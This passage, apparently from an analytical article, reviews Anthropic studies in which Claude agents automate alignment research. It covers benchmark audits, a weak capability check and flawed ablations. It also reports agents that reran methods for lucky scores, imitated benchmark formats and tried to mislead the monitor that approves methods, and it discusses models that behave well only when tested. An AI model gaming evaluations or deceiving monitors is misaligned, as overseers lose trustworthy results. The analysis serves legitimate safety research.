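The audits are consistent with this. For two failures, the team audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each. Lower ratings are better:

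| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Higher scores beyond that point may reflect luck, skill at the particular benchmarks, or real gains too small for the audit to detect. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish these explanations. A positive score also doesn't guarantee better behavior in conversation, since the deception method in the bottom row had a positive score but made the model worse there.

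### A capability check that let large drops through

Training a model to be safer can make it less useful, so the evaluator tested every model on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and following precise instructions. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the original model's.

The tests were too small for this rule to catch moderate losses. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts. If a model follows 70% of them, the interval extends about 6.4 points in each direction. Two such intervals overlap unless the scores differ by about 13 points, so a method could lose 10 points and still pass.

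Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on mathematics. If training had no effect on instruction-following, and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The true chance is higher because the ten cases share five original models and the same prompts, so they are not independent, but most of these losses are probably real.

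Chen and colleagues say in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. The public summary is less careful and says that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". A revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

The evaluator could learn more from the same prompts by comparing the two models prompt by prompt. Suppose the trained model fails 30 prompts that the original passed, and passes 8 that the original failed. The score falls by 11 points, which the existing rule would allow. But if training made no difference, the 38 changed results would split at least this unevenly only about one time in 2,000.

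A stricter rule would pass a method only if the data rule out a loss of more than, say, 3 points, but the test would then need many more prompts to avoid rejecting harmless methods.

A loose limit matters more when agents are searching against it, because the search can use up the slack. The team saw something like this in a separate experiment, where twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The evaluator rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests, and this rule was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring method scored 48 but made the model refuse too much, while the best acceptable one scored 21.6 and was exactly at the limit. Without the rule, the agents' best method would have appeared to be one that made the model safer partly by making it less helpful.

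### Thirty-nine flagged methods

After the searches, a monitor read the trajectories, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating or attempted cheating:

| What the agent did | Methods |
|---|---|
| Reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score | 26 |
| Built training data that imitated a benchmark's format | 10 |
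| Tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods | 8 |

Some methods appear in more than one row. One agent described its reruns as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three because of the failure it was flagged for, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. No flagged method became a reported result.

The rate is low partly because the protocol gave the agents few opportunities. They couldn't see the test examples, and the monitors blocked many forbidden methods before training. Most of the remaining cases were reruns, and ordinary code could remove the incentive for them. The evaluator already identifies each approved program, so it could average all of a program's scores instead of keeping only the best.

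The 13 cases without a rerun, or 0.8% of the methods, are fewer but more worrying, because they involved imitating test material or disguising a plan. A monitor is also most likely to miss them. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. If the monitor caught two-thirds of all cheating, the true rate would be about 3.7%. A future model that reasoned less openly could cheat more often and still have a lower measured rate.

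### Ablations with one run each

The team also tried to find out which parts of the system helped the agents, using sycophancy as the test case. Each row is a single search, scored after 150 methods:

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No access to one another's findings | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| A literature survey but no internet | 29.4% |

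Sharing findings appears to add about 6 points. Removing internet access also appears to add about 6 points, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues say that repeated searches under the same conditions differ by more than that, so the table can't be used to rank the parts. Ranking them would take many more searches per condition, as in any ablation with small effects and noisy runs.

Another set of runs showed larger differences. Agents that could choose any data but had to use ordinary supervised training closed 4.5% of the gap on sycophancy. When they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a teacher version of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no restrictions they closed 26.4%. The training objective therefore probably mattered more than the data, though the runs tested only sycophancy in one model, with one search per condition.

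### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In the main experiment, the agents trained only models much weaker than themselves. If AI systems are to help align their successors, weaker models will have to train stronger ones. Chen and colleagues tried a mild version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some alignment training, but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives its models.

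The agent could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 datasets. The best one had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but the two percentages don't mean that the models are almost equally safe. The agent was optimizing its score on the Petri audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The comparison also covers only ten failures. Anthropic says the dataset was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but a procedure that prepares a model for release has to cover far more than those ten. The team also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

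A more convincing test would score both models on failures and audit methods that the agent had never optimized against.

### Research that people can't grade reliably

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks already existed for them. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the rest of alignment research. Some fuzzy tasks (those without clear criteria), such as recognizing a bus in a picture, are still easy to judge. People make systematic errors in judging other fuzzy tasks. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible ether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

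Their argument doesn't assume that agents sabotage the work. An agent that learns from human approval will tend to make the errors that people don't notice, because reviewers correct the others. It may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, it might save a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test to the model being tested. People could then approve a persuasive but wrong assessment that a new model is safe.

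In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose a mistake, but in alignment people might release a dangerous model first. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about empirical work, but it also suggests that errors of judgment may do less harm in other fields.

Bowkis and colleagues single out two judgments as especially hard. One is inferring real behavior from a measurement, since nobody can safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. The other is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

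As with repeated replications, adding more tests doesn't remove a flaw they all share. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and that if it does, every test will miss a dangerous tendency. Then the chance of missing that tendency is at least 5%, however many such tests the agents add.

Chen and colleagues reply that their study avoids the danger because they use benchmarks to judge whether a fix works. The original version contrasts "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human", while the revision refers more cautiously to evaluations chosen in advance. The change is justified because people still had to decide which behaviors count as deception, which benchmarks measure them and how much capability a model may lose. The team also inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses by hand for each benchmark. Even the choice of sample size for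 the capability check can affect what the headline result means.

The August study answers part of the objection. The improvement carried over to hidden benchmarks, larger models and improvised conversations, which should not have happened if the agents had only learned to exploit the visible benchmarks. In the experiments on larger models, the team also rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognize a test. These results are good evidence that agents can reduce a known failure when people have several reasonable ways to measure it.

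The result doesn't extend to failures nobody has thought to measure, or to a model that can behave well during tests and badly otherwise. The small models in the study misbehaved openly enough for existing benchmarks to detect it. A successor that hid the same behavior could score well on every benchmark, leaving the agents no low score to improve.

Anthropic hopes the April study points to a way around this. If agents discover much better methods for learning from a weak teacher, people could use those methods to train models to judge research that humans can't grade reliably. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody could directly check whether the training had worked, because checking would require the judgment people lack. The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter, since the best method recovered less than half the gap on code and the one test on a production model showed no clear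 gain.

To make progress on this question, Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with research that experts can grade but non-experts can't, or with completed projects whose results the model hasn't seen. They also propose having one team use agents to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team use its own agents to look for them. Counting the errors the second team misses would measure how well people can supervise this kind of work, which neither of the Anthropic studies set out to measure.
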